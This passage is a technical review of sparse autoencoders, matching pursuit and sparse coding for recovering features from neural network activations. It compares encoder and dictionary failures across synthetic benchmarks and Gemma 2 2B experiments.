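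The known-dictionary test comes closest to measuring the amortization gap because it is the only one that isolates inference. Sparse coding's lead in the last test is a recovery gap, and inference on the trained dictionary seems to account for little of it. ITO uses the same kind of solver that performed best with the true atoms, but it gained almost nothing with the SAE's atoms.

However, the SAE and the MLPs differ only in their encoders, and the MLPs learned better atoms. Poor inference during training may therefore damage the dictionary, and a solver used only after training can't repair it.

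In the paper's stated objectives for the known-dictionary test, ITO had a sparsity penalty and the encoders had none. With 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, many codes reconstruct an input exactly, so part of ITO's lead may come from the penalty. But O'Neill and colleagues note that they may have underestimated ITO because they did not use matching pursuit or gradient pursuit for it.

The signs of the coefficients are another problem, because half of the draws from a standard normal distribution are negative and a ReLU latent cannot return a negative value. With 3 of 16 atoms active, a latent that reproduces every positive coefficient exactly and returns zero for every negative one has a correlation of only 0.73 with the true coefficient. If the experiments used signed codes as described, scores well below 1 may be weak evidence of interference between atoms, and any method that could return negative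 values had an unrelated advantage.

### Changing the size and shape of the data

O'Neill and colleagues then varied the number of sources and measurements, with 3 or 9 atoms active. Sparse coding beat the SAE in essentially every setting. Its advantage was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that a solver can recover the codes, as expected, because a solver cannot find a code that the input does not determine. The MLPs and the SAE scored about the same, with the MLPs slightly ahead as the number of measurements grew. These experiments all compared complete methods, each with its own dictionary.

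A larger run used 1,000 sources, 200 measurements, 20 active atoms and 500,000 training samples. It repeated only the test with known codes, so it did not test ITO or sparse coding. MLPs with 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units again beat the one-layer encoder, by slightly more than before. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the increase to greater interference in higher dimensions. But the larger problem is less crowded by the usual measure, in which the number of measurements needed is proportional to $K\ln(N/K)$, where $N$ is the number of sources and $K$ the number of active atoms. This quantity is about 5 for the small problem and 78 for the large one, and the runs had 1.6 and 2.6 times as many measurements, respectively. Because the larger run changed the difficulty as well as the size, this single comparison does not establish how the gap grows with scale.

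Features in a language model also differ greatly in how often they occur. To imitate this, O'Neill and colleagues drew the active atoms from a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, in which a few atoms are common and most are rare, and gave the common ones larger coefficients. They report these approximate scores on the codes:

| What the methods knew | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
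| True codes (MLPs) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True dictionary (peak score) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

The uneven data made inference easier when the dictionary was correct, but made it harder to find the codes and dictionary together, so the extra difficulty must come from learning the dictionary. A rare atom appears in few training examples, yet the MCC counts it as much as a common one. Sparse coding still performed best when neither the codes nor the dictionary were known, but by a smaller margin.

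Surprisingly, at equal frequencies, networks trained on the true codes scored lower than methods that did not use them. The training loss, cosine similarity, may explain this, because it does not depend on the overall length of a code, while the MCC depends on how each coefficient varies across inputs. Scores are therefore easier to compare within a test than between tests.

O'Neill and colleagues used a basic version of sparse coding that updated the codes and the dictionary at the same time by gradient descent. They also tried a standard library implementation, which alternates between solving the L1 problem with least-angle regression (LARS) and updating the dictionary. It did better than their SAE, MLPs and basic sparse coding on reconstruction, codes and dictionary. The 10% lead in the main test may therefore understate what a good solver can achieve on this data.

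Their basic version also represented coefficients as exponentials, which are never exactly zero, so every latent counted as active. To fix this, they trained the model for 20,000 steps, optimized the test codes for another 1,000, and kept only the $k$ largest coefficients of each code. Building the top-k selection into the optimization made the codes sparser, but reconstruction and MCC were disappointing, which they attribute to a learning rate that was too low. They expected better tuning to improve results at every sparsity level, but did not demonstrate this.

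### Encoders missing from the comparison

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests used a fixed number of active atoms and features that occur independently. Correlated features could help a one-layer encoder, which can adapt its directions to common combinations, but they could also lead to absorption, and neither effect can appear in these data. The main tests also used an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty rather than a TopK or JumpReLU encoder, so part of the SAE's deficit might come from shrinkage and disappear with a newer encoder.

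*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the choice of encoder can greatly change an SAE's results, even on the same data. The synthetic data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered the feature directions almost perfectly. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained 67–73% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four found only the most common features.

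Newer encoders still leave a gap even when the dictionary is good. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions and about 60 active per sample, then kept the dictionaries and recomputed the codes with FISTA. The learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. FISTA raised the MCC from 0.83 to 0.98 for a ReLU SAE, and from 0.86 to 0.95 for a TopK SAE with the number of active latents held at 60. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty cannot explain the TopK result.

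### Counting operations

O'Neill and colleagues also compared the methods by computation, plotting the MCC against the total number of arithmetic operations. They found that MLPs of every width overtook the one-layer encoder's final score at about the same total. In the known-dictionary test, they counted no training operations for ITO, which has no encoder to train, but more operations for each input. With $M$ dimensions and $N$ atoms, each ITO iteration takes about $4MN$ operations. Leaving out training makes sense if the dictionary is supplied, but for a language model, someone first has to train an SAE to obtain it.

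They report that sparse coding reached its higher score with about as many operations as an MLP with 256 hidden units. But their printed formula for sparse coding counts the multiplication by the dictionary once for the whole dataset, although every input needs its own. For 1,024 inputs, this understates the operations needed for inference by a factor of about 17. The larger run has a similar discrepancy. The MLPs there overtook the one-layer encoder at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, but the printed formulas, applied to every sample in the run, give only about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ for training the widest MLP from start to finish.

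Even with correct counts, sparse coding appears to need little computation on a problem this small, where the dictionary has 128 entries and the MLP encoder with 256 hidden units has 6,144 weights. The proportions change on a language model. One version of the GPT-2 experiment used an MLP encoder with 4,224 hidden units, half as many as the version described earlier. Even this smaller encoder takes about 149 million operations per token, nearly six times the 26 million for a one-layer encoder with as many latents, although the lay summary by O'Neill and colleagues describes this kind of encoder as needing "only slightly more computation". A hundred dense solver steps on a dictionary of the same size would take about 5.2 billion operations.

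The cost grows with the width of the model and the number of atoms. Take an activation vector from Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 entries, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. Each entry of the encoder matrix requires one multiplication and one addition, so an encoder pass takes

$$2MN = 2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 75 \text{ million operations.}$$

A dense ISTA step multiplies by both $D$ and $D^{\top}$, which takes $4MN$ operations, or about 151 million. A hundred steps take 15 billion per token. A forward pass through a language model takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 billion for a model with 2 billion parameters. Solving for the sparse code of one activation vector at one layer would therefore take almost four times as many operations as running the whole model on that token.

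### What sparsity, stored products and warm starts save

Much of that work is avoidable. If only 60 atoms are active, the reconstruction needs only 60 columns of $D$ and takes about 0.3 million operations instead of 75 million. This halves the computation in each step. The other half remains because the residual is dense and the solver has to compare it with every atom.

Stored inner products remove most of that half too. The gradient depends on

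$$D^{\top}(x - Dz) = D^{\top}x - (D^{\top}D)z ,$$

so the solver can compute $D^{\top}x$ once per input and $D^{\top}D$ once per dictionary. With 60 active atoms, each later step combines 60 columns of $D^{\top}D$, at a cost of about 2 million operations. For a dense code, the same rearrangement would take $2N^2$, or 537 million operations per step, which is worse than the original method.

| Computation for one token | Operations |
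|---|---|
| One encoder pass | 75 million |
| 100 dense ISTA steps | 15.1 billion |
| 100 steps, reconstructing from 60 active atoms | 7.6 billion |
| 100 steps with stored inner products, 60 active atoms | 0.27 billion |

The last figure is less than the computation required for four encoder passes. It applies only if the code stays sparse throughout, but early ISTA steps can activate many more atoms than the final code needs. Storing the matrix $D^{\top}D$, which has 268 million entries, also takes about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For a dictionary of 524,288 atoms, the largest that Vafaii and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the matrix would take about 1.1 terabytes.

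Computing $D^{\top}D$ takes as much computation as 16,384 encoder passes. That is negligible for a finished dictionary, but training changes the dictionary at every update. With 4,096 tokens per update, recomputing the matrix each time would add the equivalent of four encoder passes per token.

Orthogonal matching pursuit can use the same trick. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad developed a version of the algorithm for this purpose in *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. However, reducing the number of operations does not always reduce the running time. *Efficient batched CPU/GPU implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Python* (2024) reports that one precomputation saved up to 15% of the running time and another only about 1%, and both required more memory. Graphics processors multiply large dense matrices very efficiently but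 are slower, per operation, at collecting a different set of columns for each input.

With a warm start, the solver begins from the encoder's code, as ITO did in the known-dictionary test. If that code is already close to the solution, the solver needs fewer steps, though each step takes as much computation as before. Ten dense steps on the Gemma example would take 1.5 billion operations. Because the L1 problem is convex, a warm start does not change the minimum loss the solver can eventually reach.

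Classical dictionary learning can also get warm starts by passing over the same inputs many times and resuming from the code it last found for each one. O'Neill and colleagues trained their sparse coding on only 1,024 inputs, so storing the codes was easy. Vafaii and colleagues report that the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens. Storing just the 60 active coefficients for each token would require 480 billion numbers and their positions, and this helps only if training returns to the same tokens.

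Choi and colleagues measured running times for a method that solves for every code with a few dozen dense steps. On Pythia-160M, with 768 dimensions and 12,288 atoms, inference took 8.22 microseconds per token, compared with 0.14 for a ReLU encoder. The ratio of 59 is close to the 69 expected from operation counts. At that speed, 100 dense steps for each of 8 billion Gemma activation vectors would take about nine days, while one-layer encoding would take about an hour and a quarter.

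The difference is smaller in training, where an SAE must also compute gradients for its encoder. Choi and colleagues report 10.45 microseconds per token for their method and 0.97 for the ReLU SAE. For the 500 million tokens they used, that is about an hour and a half and eight minutes, respectively.

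## Matching pursuit as the encoder, 2025 to 2026

Matching pursuit needs roughly one round per active atom, usually far fewer than the hundred ISTA steps considered above, so it is practical to run throughout training. Valérie Costa and her co-authors did this in two papers from June 2025, first with small images and then, in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, with vision models. Their design, the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), reconstructs activations better than one-layer SAEs do. Researchers disagree about whether it does so by finding features that one-layer encoders miss or by fitting interference.

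### Training through the solver

An MP-SAE has a dictionary and a bias but no encoder matrix. For each input it subtracts the bias and runs $T$ rounds of matching pursuit on the decoder's atoms. If the chosen atoms are $j_1, \dots, j_T$, the final residual is

$$r^{(T)} = (I - d_{j_T}d_{j_T}^{\top})\cdots(I - d_{j_1}d_{j_1}^{\top})\,x ,$$

where each factor removes the component along one atom. Training minimizes the squared length of this residual by gradient descent through all the rounds, which moves the chosen atoms so that less is left over. The number of rounds caps the L0, so there is no sparsity penalty and no shrinkage from one. The model also has about half the parameters of an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents.

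What this adds to a one-layer encoder is easiest to see in the second round. If the algorithm picks $d_1$ first, the coefficient it then gives $d_2$ is

$$d_2^{\top}\big(x - (d_1^{\top}x)\,d_1\big) = \big(d_2 - (d_1^{\top}d_2)\,d_1\big)^{\top}x .$$

The direction that reads $d_2$ therefore depends on what came before. For the earlier pair $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, it is $(0, 0.8)$ after $d_1$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ if $d_2$ comes first. A one-layer encoder has to use a single direction for every input. (The first visit still recovers only 64% of the true coefficient of $d_2$, and the rest has to wait for later rounds, if $T$ allows any.)

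Both papers restate three classical properties of matching pursuit. Each round leaves the residual perpendicular to the atom just chosen and lowers its squared length by exactly the square of the amount added. With unlimited rounds, the reconstruction approaches the best one the atoms allow. This convergence result holds for the version that picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product, but the algorithm Costa and colleagues print uses the signed value. If the only atoms are $d_1$ and $d_2$, which are perpendicular, and the input is $-d_1$, the printed rule picks $d_2$ because its inner product is zero and that of $d_1$ is negative. It then subtracts nothing and repeats the same choice forever.

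Because the error never rises, a user can change the number of rounds after training. On activations from the image model DINOv2, each extra atom lowered the MP-SAE's error, even beyond the number used in training. TopK SAEs often got worse when they had to keep more latents than they had trained with, and ReLU SAEs levelled off. The same pattern held on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories, with 100 active latents in training. TopK SAEs got worse because of interference between latents. The extra latents add their inner products with $x$ without subtracting what the other latents already account for, so the reconstruction overshoots.

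The guarantee concerns reconstruction alone. An added atom reduces the error whether or not its feature is present.

### Overlap within a level of a hierarchy

The design rests on a view of how networks arrange related concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites evidence that a language model gives a general concept and its special cases perpendicular directions, while special cases of the same concept may overlap with one another. Write $\ell(i)$ for the level of concept $i$ in such a hierarchy. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

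$$d_i^{\top}d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j) .$$

Within a level, any overlap is allowed.

Matching pursuit suits this structure. Suppose an input contains a parent with coefficient $a$ and one of its children with coefficient $b$, and a second, absent child has cosine similarity $\rho$ with the first. The inner products are $a$, $b$ and $\rho b$. The algorithm selects the larger of $a$ and $b$, then the other, so the code is exact after two rounds for any $\rho$ below 1. A tied TopK encoder can fail on the same input. If $a = 1$, $b = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the inner products are 1, 1.5 and 1.35, so the encoder keeps both children and drops the parent.

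To test whether training finds such dictionaries, the team built a tree of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven are at the top level, and three of these have three children each. Exactly one top-level concept is active at a time, with at most one of its children, which gives an average L0 of 1.36. The comparison included two newer one-layer designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active latents varies between inputs. A Matryoshka SAE, which its inventors designed to prevent absorption, trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents.

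| Cosine within a level | MP-SAE | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact dictionary and codes | Parents absorbed into children | Avoids absorption in some runs, but makes siblings overlap negatively |
| 0.3 | Exact | Absorption, with some of the overlap captured | Inconsistent between runs |
| 0.6 | Keeps levels apart, captures part of the overlap | Captures part of the overlap, mainly among children | Misses the overlap |
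| 0.9 | Keeps levels apart, loses the overlap | Degraded | Degraded |

With the true atoms, two rounds give the exact code at every overlap in the table. The MP-SAE's failures at overlaps of 0.6 and 0.9 must therefore come from learning the dictionary.

The MP-SAE's success at overlaps of 0 and 0.3 is partly due to the set-up. The other SAEs were trained toward an average of 1.36 active latents, while the MP-SAE had no such target and kept adding atoms until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or it found no new ones. Absorption is useful because it reduces the number of active latents, which gave the MP-SAE no advantage here. Fixing the number of rounds restores the incentive for absorption. For example, if a parent and child both have strength 1 and only one round is available, the faithful dictionary leaves a squared error of 1, while the absorbed atom $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$ leaves none.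 The zero-overlap case also involves no superposition, since 20 perpendicular concepts fit exactly in 20 dimensions.

### Digits, photographs and captions

Costa and colleagues trained an MP-SAE and ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs directly on the pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, the MP-SAE had the lowest reconstruction error at every L0 they tried. With the L0 fixed at 10, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off.

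The atoms it used most often look like pen strokes, and those with the highest average activation look like whole digits. The digit-like atoms usually came in the first rounds. In one example, the first two atoms gave the outline of a zero with a stray stroke inside it, and later atoms refined the contour. Greedy selection favours this order because the most is left to reconstruct in the early rounds. But the algorithm doesn't require training to produce whole digits for the first rounds and strokes for the later ones, so this division reflects something about the data.

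The team also measured overlap with the Babel function, which sums an atom's absolute inner products with its $r$ closest neighbours and takes the largest sum over all atoms in the dictionary. For the three atoms at 120 degrees, it is 0.5 for one neighbour and 1 for two. MP-SAEs learned dictionaries with more overlap than the one-layer SAEs did, but the atoms they used together on an input overlapped less. This held for MNIST, vision models and the small story model.

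Part of that result follows from greedy selection, which rarely activates near-duplicates together, whatever the data. An MP-SAE can therefore contain many similar atoms. These may capture fine distinctions that a one-layer SAE cannot, or they may just give the solver more ways to reduce the error.

The larger test used four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and an ordinary vision transformer), with 25 atoms per dimension and 1.3 million photographs. The MP-SAE explained more variance at comparable sparsity on all four. *From Flat to Hierarchical* takes this as indirect evidence that the MP-SAE may capture some of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues could not remove from Gemma Scope SAEs with gradient pursuit. But explained variance measures only the total error, so we can't tell from it which part shrank.

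The most striking result concerns CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space. SAEs trained on both usually learn separate latents for each. The team gave each latent a modality score,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]} ,$$

which is near 1 if the latent responds to images, near 0 if it responds to text, and in between if it responds to both. On about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with five active latents per input, the scores of one-layer SAEs clustered at the two ends. Many of the MP-SAE's were near the middle, and the team concludes that these latents are genuinely multimodal. Their explanation is that the early rounds remove what is specific to images or to text, so that the shared meaning remains.

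A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a latent represents the same concept in images and text. A latent that fires on photographs of zebras and captions about kitchens would also score 0.5, as would one that the solver uses to fit small residuals of every kind. A better test would check whether a latent that fires on an image also fires on that image's caption.

The team presents the MP-SAE as a tool for hierarchical concepts, not as a better general-purpose SAE, and warns that its assumptions may suit other kinds of structure poorly.

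### Stored activations as atoms

The dictionary may need little training if per-input inference is powerful enough. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses a model's own activation vectors as dictionary atoms.

1. Start with a few common activations.
2. Decompose each new activation with matching pursuit, using the current dictionary and a fixed L0.
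3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold $\tau$, scale the new activation to length 1 and add it as an atom.
4. Remove duplicates.

A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error. The method uses no gradient descent. Each atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. These labels carry over between models, so researchers can compare two models by how many labels their dictionaries share.

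To build a dictionary, Leask and colleagues needed about a million tokens, roughly 1% of what an SAE requires, and about 1% of the training time. This let them build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a single consumer graphics card, when the largest model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters. When they replaced a language model's activations with reconstructions, its prediction loss was similar to or slightly higher than with SAEs on Pythia models, and substantially higher on Gemma 2 2B. Automated interpretability scores were comparable to those of SAEs.

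ITDA has no learned encoder, so its shortfall on Gemma more likely comes from the dictionary, although a greedy solver can also miss good codes. Each atom is a stored activation, which is a sum of all the features present at one token. An activation for the word "short" includes the "starts with S" direction along with everything else about that word in that sentence. Selection by absolute value lets the solver subtract one atom from another, but isolating a single feature takes several atoms. On Pythia, even such a dictionary can reconstruct well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the atoms are features.

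### MP-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B

In December 2025, David Chanin, who led the absorption study, trained MP-SAEs on a larger language model, Gemma 2 2B. He trained them on layer 12 with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0, either 85 or 265.

The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction in both cases, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the worst. The order changed on tasks meant to measure whether latents are useful. Chanin tested sparse probing, in which a classifier has to recognize a labelled property from only a few latents, on more than 140 datasets. The MP-SAEs did clearly worse than the others with either one latent or 16. They also had much higher absorption on SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs on language models, where the Matryoshka SAEs did best.

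The high absorption in MP-SAEs on Gemma is surprising because they had none in the tree experiment. The different stopping rules may explain it. On Gemma, all the models had a limited number of active latents and could not reconstruct everything, so each latent saved by absorption could represent something else. Tied weights prevented absorption in one-layer toy models, but they do not prevent it in an MP-SAE, because matching pursuit first subtracts the child latent along with the parent direction it has absorbed, leaving nothing for the parent latent to detect.

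Training an MP-SAE was slow, partly because the rounds have to run one after another. With a cap of 300 or 400 rounds, it took about a day on one H100 graphics processor, while the other SAEs took about two hours. Without a cap, it could take more than 100 hours. A version that ran exactly 85 rounds on every input trained more than three times as fast as the capped one and reconstructed slightly better. None of the MP-SAEs had dead latents, even though Chanin used no extra loss to prevent them.

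He describes the work as an informal investigation, and it covered one layer of one model. He did not constrain the atoms to length 1, and they became shorter in the sparser MP-SAEs. Subtracting the contribution of a shorter atom does not leave the residual exactly perpendicular to that atom. If the atom has length 0.9, 19% of its inner product with the residual remains after the round.

The scores may also be unreliable. A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), found that two SAEBench measures should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. The Gemma comparison left out those two measures because MP-SAEs were too slow to run on them. Its probing and absorption results agree with each other, but they should be repeated with several training runs.

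### A benchmark with known features

On a language model, nobody can check whether the extra variance that an MP-SAE explains comes from real features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a synthetic data set for such questions. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, most of them rare, with an average of 34 active at once. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together. Weaker correlations link features across the data set. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

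They trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds per setting. They gave each SAE 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs on language models probably also have too few. The MP-SAEs again explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC (here the average cosine between learned and true directions) and on F1, which measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. This broad pattern held across different correlations, firing rates and hierarchy depths.

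Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with the L0 fixed at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap grew, the one-layer SAEs explained less variance, as expected, but the MP-SAE explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that the MP-SAE overfits the interference, and suggest that this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat in practice.

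A rough calculation with pure noise shows how this can happen. It uses 4,096 random atoms and a random vector that contains none of them. Twenty-five rounds of matching pursuit remove about a quarter of the vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and more than half in 256, because in fewer dimensions some atom always points roughly along what remains of the vector. Keeping the 25 largest inner products in a single pass removes only about a fifth in either case. The atoms selected this way all point partly along the vector, so their sum overshoots it, and the overshoot grows as they align more closely with it. A trained encoder could compensate by shrinking its coefficients, but it would then shrink those of real features too.

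The benchmark has no added noise, but features that have no latent of their own act like noise. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, an input will often contain such features. Matching pursuit can approximate their directions with whatever atoms happen to align with them, which lowers the error but also activates latents whose features are absent.

### What the benchmark can and cannot decide

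The finding is the best evidence for the overfitting objection, since the true features are known. It is weaker evidence on whether stronger inference can reveal features that one-layer encoders miss, because the standard version of the benchmark has few such features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features and reached an average F1 of 0.974. Such a probe is one projection followed by a threshold, like a latent in a one-layer encoder. So a one-layer encoder with the right weights could detect almost all of these features, which leaves a solver little room to do better.

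In the crowded versions, by contrast, 34 of 16,384 features are active, so $k\ln(N/k)$ is about 210. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in simulations that nonlinear recovery begins at about twice that many dimensions, or about 420. By that estimate, 256 dimensions are too few for any solver to recover an arbitrary code, even with the true dictionary, so some decline in MCC and F1 was unavoidable. The rise in explained variance is more informative because it shows that the MP-SAE's reconstruction kept improving while its latents got worse.

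Theory also suggests that a solver should help most when features differ greatly in strength. The benchmark tests this by increasing the spread of each feature's activations. F1 fell for every type of SAE, and the MP-SAE did not score highest. Ordinary L1 SAEs had the best MCC at the widest spread, a result that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

A smaller amount of extra inference, by contrast, improved results on the same data. Chanin had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, search for better SAE designs on the benchmark. It raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, about as high as the probes. The MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Much of the gain came from changes to training, such as starting with more active latents and gradually reducing their number, but a change to the encoder added a few percentage points. The agent adapted LISTA so that, after the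 usual one-layer pass, the encoder applies the same matrix to the residual and adds 0.3 times the result as a correction.

One such correction worked best. With more than three, or with a learned weight in place of 0.3, the SAE explained more variance but its latents tracked the true features less well, as in the MP-SAE. This suggests that extra inference helps up to a point, after which training uses it to improve reconstruction rather than to recover the true features. The evidence is thin because the agent tuned its designs on the same synthetic model used to score them. When Chanin tried the encoder on language models, the 0.3 version seemed to fail, and he could not distinguish the effect of smaller corrections from noise.

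The evidence for the more hopeful reading of MP-SAEs is mainly explained variance, overlap and modality scores, which could all look the same if the solver were fitting interference. The only test of that reading against known features was the small tree, where the number of rounds was effectively free. A much larger synthetic test supports the overfitting reading, as do the Gemma results, though less firmly. None of these experiments shows that matching pursuit itself chooses worse latents than a one-layer encoder would from the same atoms, because every SAE in them learned its own dictionary. An MP-SAE's poor F1 could come from the atoms it learned, the way it selects among them, or both. Running matching pursuit on a Matryoshka SAE's dictionary, and fitting a one-layer encoder to an MP-SAE's dictionary, would separate these two causes.

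## Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault, 2026

Both MP-SAEs and ordinary SAEs can fail because of their atoms or because of how they select among them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate the two causes on synthetic data by replacing one part at a time. They conclude that the dictionary is at fault, because a solver that uses an SAE's atoms does barely better than the SAE's own encoder. But some of their results suggest the opposite, and an encoder can also ruin a dictionary during training.

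### A pair of concepts missing from training

Their test checks whether a method can handle familiar concepts in a new combination. The smallest version has three concepts in two dimensions. Concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do concepts 2 and 3, but concepts 1 and 3 occur together only in the test, which makes those inputs out-of-distribution. The task is to decide whether the coefficient of concept 1 is above 0.5.

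The three atoms at 120 degrees show why a linear probe fails. The projection that reads $z_1$ correctly on the training pairs gives $z_1 - z_3$ on the new pair. A probe that thresholds this projection at 0.5 makes no mistakes in training. On the new pair, if both coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it detects only a quarter of the cases in which $z_1$ is above 0.5, and its accuracy is 62.5%. An exact solver with the true atoms makes no errors.

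Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for the probe's accuracy at other angles when the first atom is twice as long as the other two. At 120 degrees the formula gives 75%, since a longer atom makes concept 1 stand out more. Under their assumptions, the probe's only errors are failures to detect concept 1 when it is present. If concept 1 were a sign of danger, these errors would be dangerous inputs classified as safe.

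The larger experiments have up to 10,000 concepts, usually with 10 active at once. In training, concept 1 occurs only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test, it is always active, and the other active concepts come from the second half. Active coefficients are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. For $N$ concepts with $k$ active, the number of dimensions is about $2k\ln(N/k)$, close to the minimum for recovering the codes. With 10 active, that is 47 dimensions for 100 concepts and about 139 for 10,000.

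### Replacing one part at a time

The comparison includes DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by sparse coding and uses FISTA to compute the codes. Two other methods keep a trained SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the SAE's code. Accuracy is measured with a simple classifier trained on each method's codes and tested on the new combinations.

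| Method | Dictionary | Source of the code | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True atoms | FISTA | Accuracy about 0.97, up to 10,000 concepts |
| DL-FISTA | Learned by sparse coding | FISTA | Accuracy 0.92 up to 500 concepts; MCC about 0.3 at 10,000 |
| SAE | Learned with an encoder | Encoder | MCC mostly 0.15–0.4 |
| Frozen dictionary | The SAE's | FISTA from zero | About the same as the SAE |
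| Warm start | The SAE's | FISTA from the SAE's code | About the same as the SAE |
| Linear probe | None | Linear map trained on the true codes | Accuracy 0.83, compared with 0.92 for DL-FISTA |

The oracle's results show that a solver with the right atoms can handle the new combinations. The two swaps are the main evidence that the dictionary is at fault, but they amount to one test because FISTA, run for 100 iterations, reached the same solution from either starting point, as it must on a convex problem.

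The paper reports the oracle's MCC inconsistently, as at least 0.95 at every size in one passage and at least 0.83 in the conclusion. The first figure appears to describe familiar combinations and the second new ones. That might explain the difference, because almost half of the concepts never occur in the test, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Both figures are far above the SAEs' scores, but the difference matters for the claim that recovery is "near-perfect", since a correlation of 0.95 accounts for 90% of the variance and one of 0.83 for only 69%.

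With 100 concepts, more data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training vectors to 0.98 with 1,000, and its accuracy reached 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. The TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 vectors. The JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

DL-FISTA may also have failed with many concepts because it had too little data. The experiments that varied the number of concepts always used 5,000 training vectors. With 10,000 concepts and 10 active at a time, each concept occurs in about five of them. A dictionary of that size could store every training vector as an atom and reconstruct each one with a single active atom, without learning any concept. Its L1 penalty would also be smaller than the true dictionary's. For 10 nearly perpendicular atoms with coefficients between 0 and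 1, the average L1 norm is 5 for the true code and about 1.8 for the memorized one.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that scalable dictionary learning is the key open problem. Their experiments do not show whether DL-FISTA would still fail at 10,000 concepts with enough data. SAEs on language models usually train on far more vectors than they have atoms.

### A good dictionary with a poor encoder

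The TopK SAE is an exception to the paper's conclusion. With 100 concepts, it learned a good dictionary, and most of the error came from the encoder. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, roughly as high as DL-FISTA's. Running FISTA on these atoms gave an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations. The TopK encoder reached only 0.35–0.45, even on familiar combinations, and about half of the latents it activated were wrong. Choi and colleagues likewise found that FISTA improved the codes when a TopK SAE had learned accurate atoms.

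Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge the exception and attribute TopK's better dictionary to its fixed number of active latents, but add that the advantage disappears at larger sizes. With 5,000 concepts, only about 3% of the latents that TopK activated were correct, and its atoms were also poor according to the main text. However, one figure caption gives TopK's atoms a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size. If the caption is correct, the encoder is also at fault in the larger experiments.

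The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had much worse dictionaries, but their codes were barely sparse. Their training used a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. The penalties may not be directly comparable, because losses can be averaged in different ways, but the codes show that the SAEs' penalty was too weak. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents to describe a vector of about 125 dimensions. With smaller dictionaries, these SAEs seem to have activated about 90% of their latents.

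With that many active atoms, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data, so training did little to make the atoms match individual concepts. The poor dictionaries may therefore be due more to the weak penalty than to the use of an encoder. TopK does enforce sparsity, so comparing it with DL-FISTA is fairer, and both learned good atoms with 100 concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues noticed the difference in penalties and tried a wide range of penalties for FISTA. This tests whether they chose a poor setting for inference, but it cannot repair a dictionary trained under the wrong penalty. Trying more penalties also made the swap look more useful. With 5,000 concepts, FISTA at its best penalty raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, which is an improvement but still far below the oracle.

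### How wrong codes damage a dictionary

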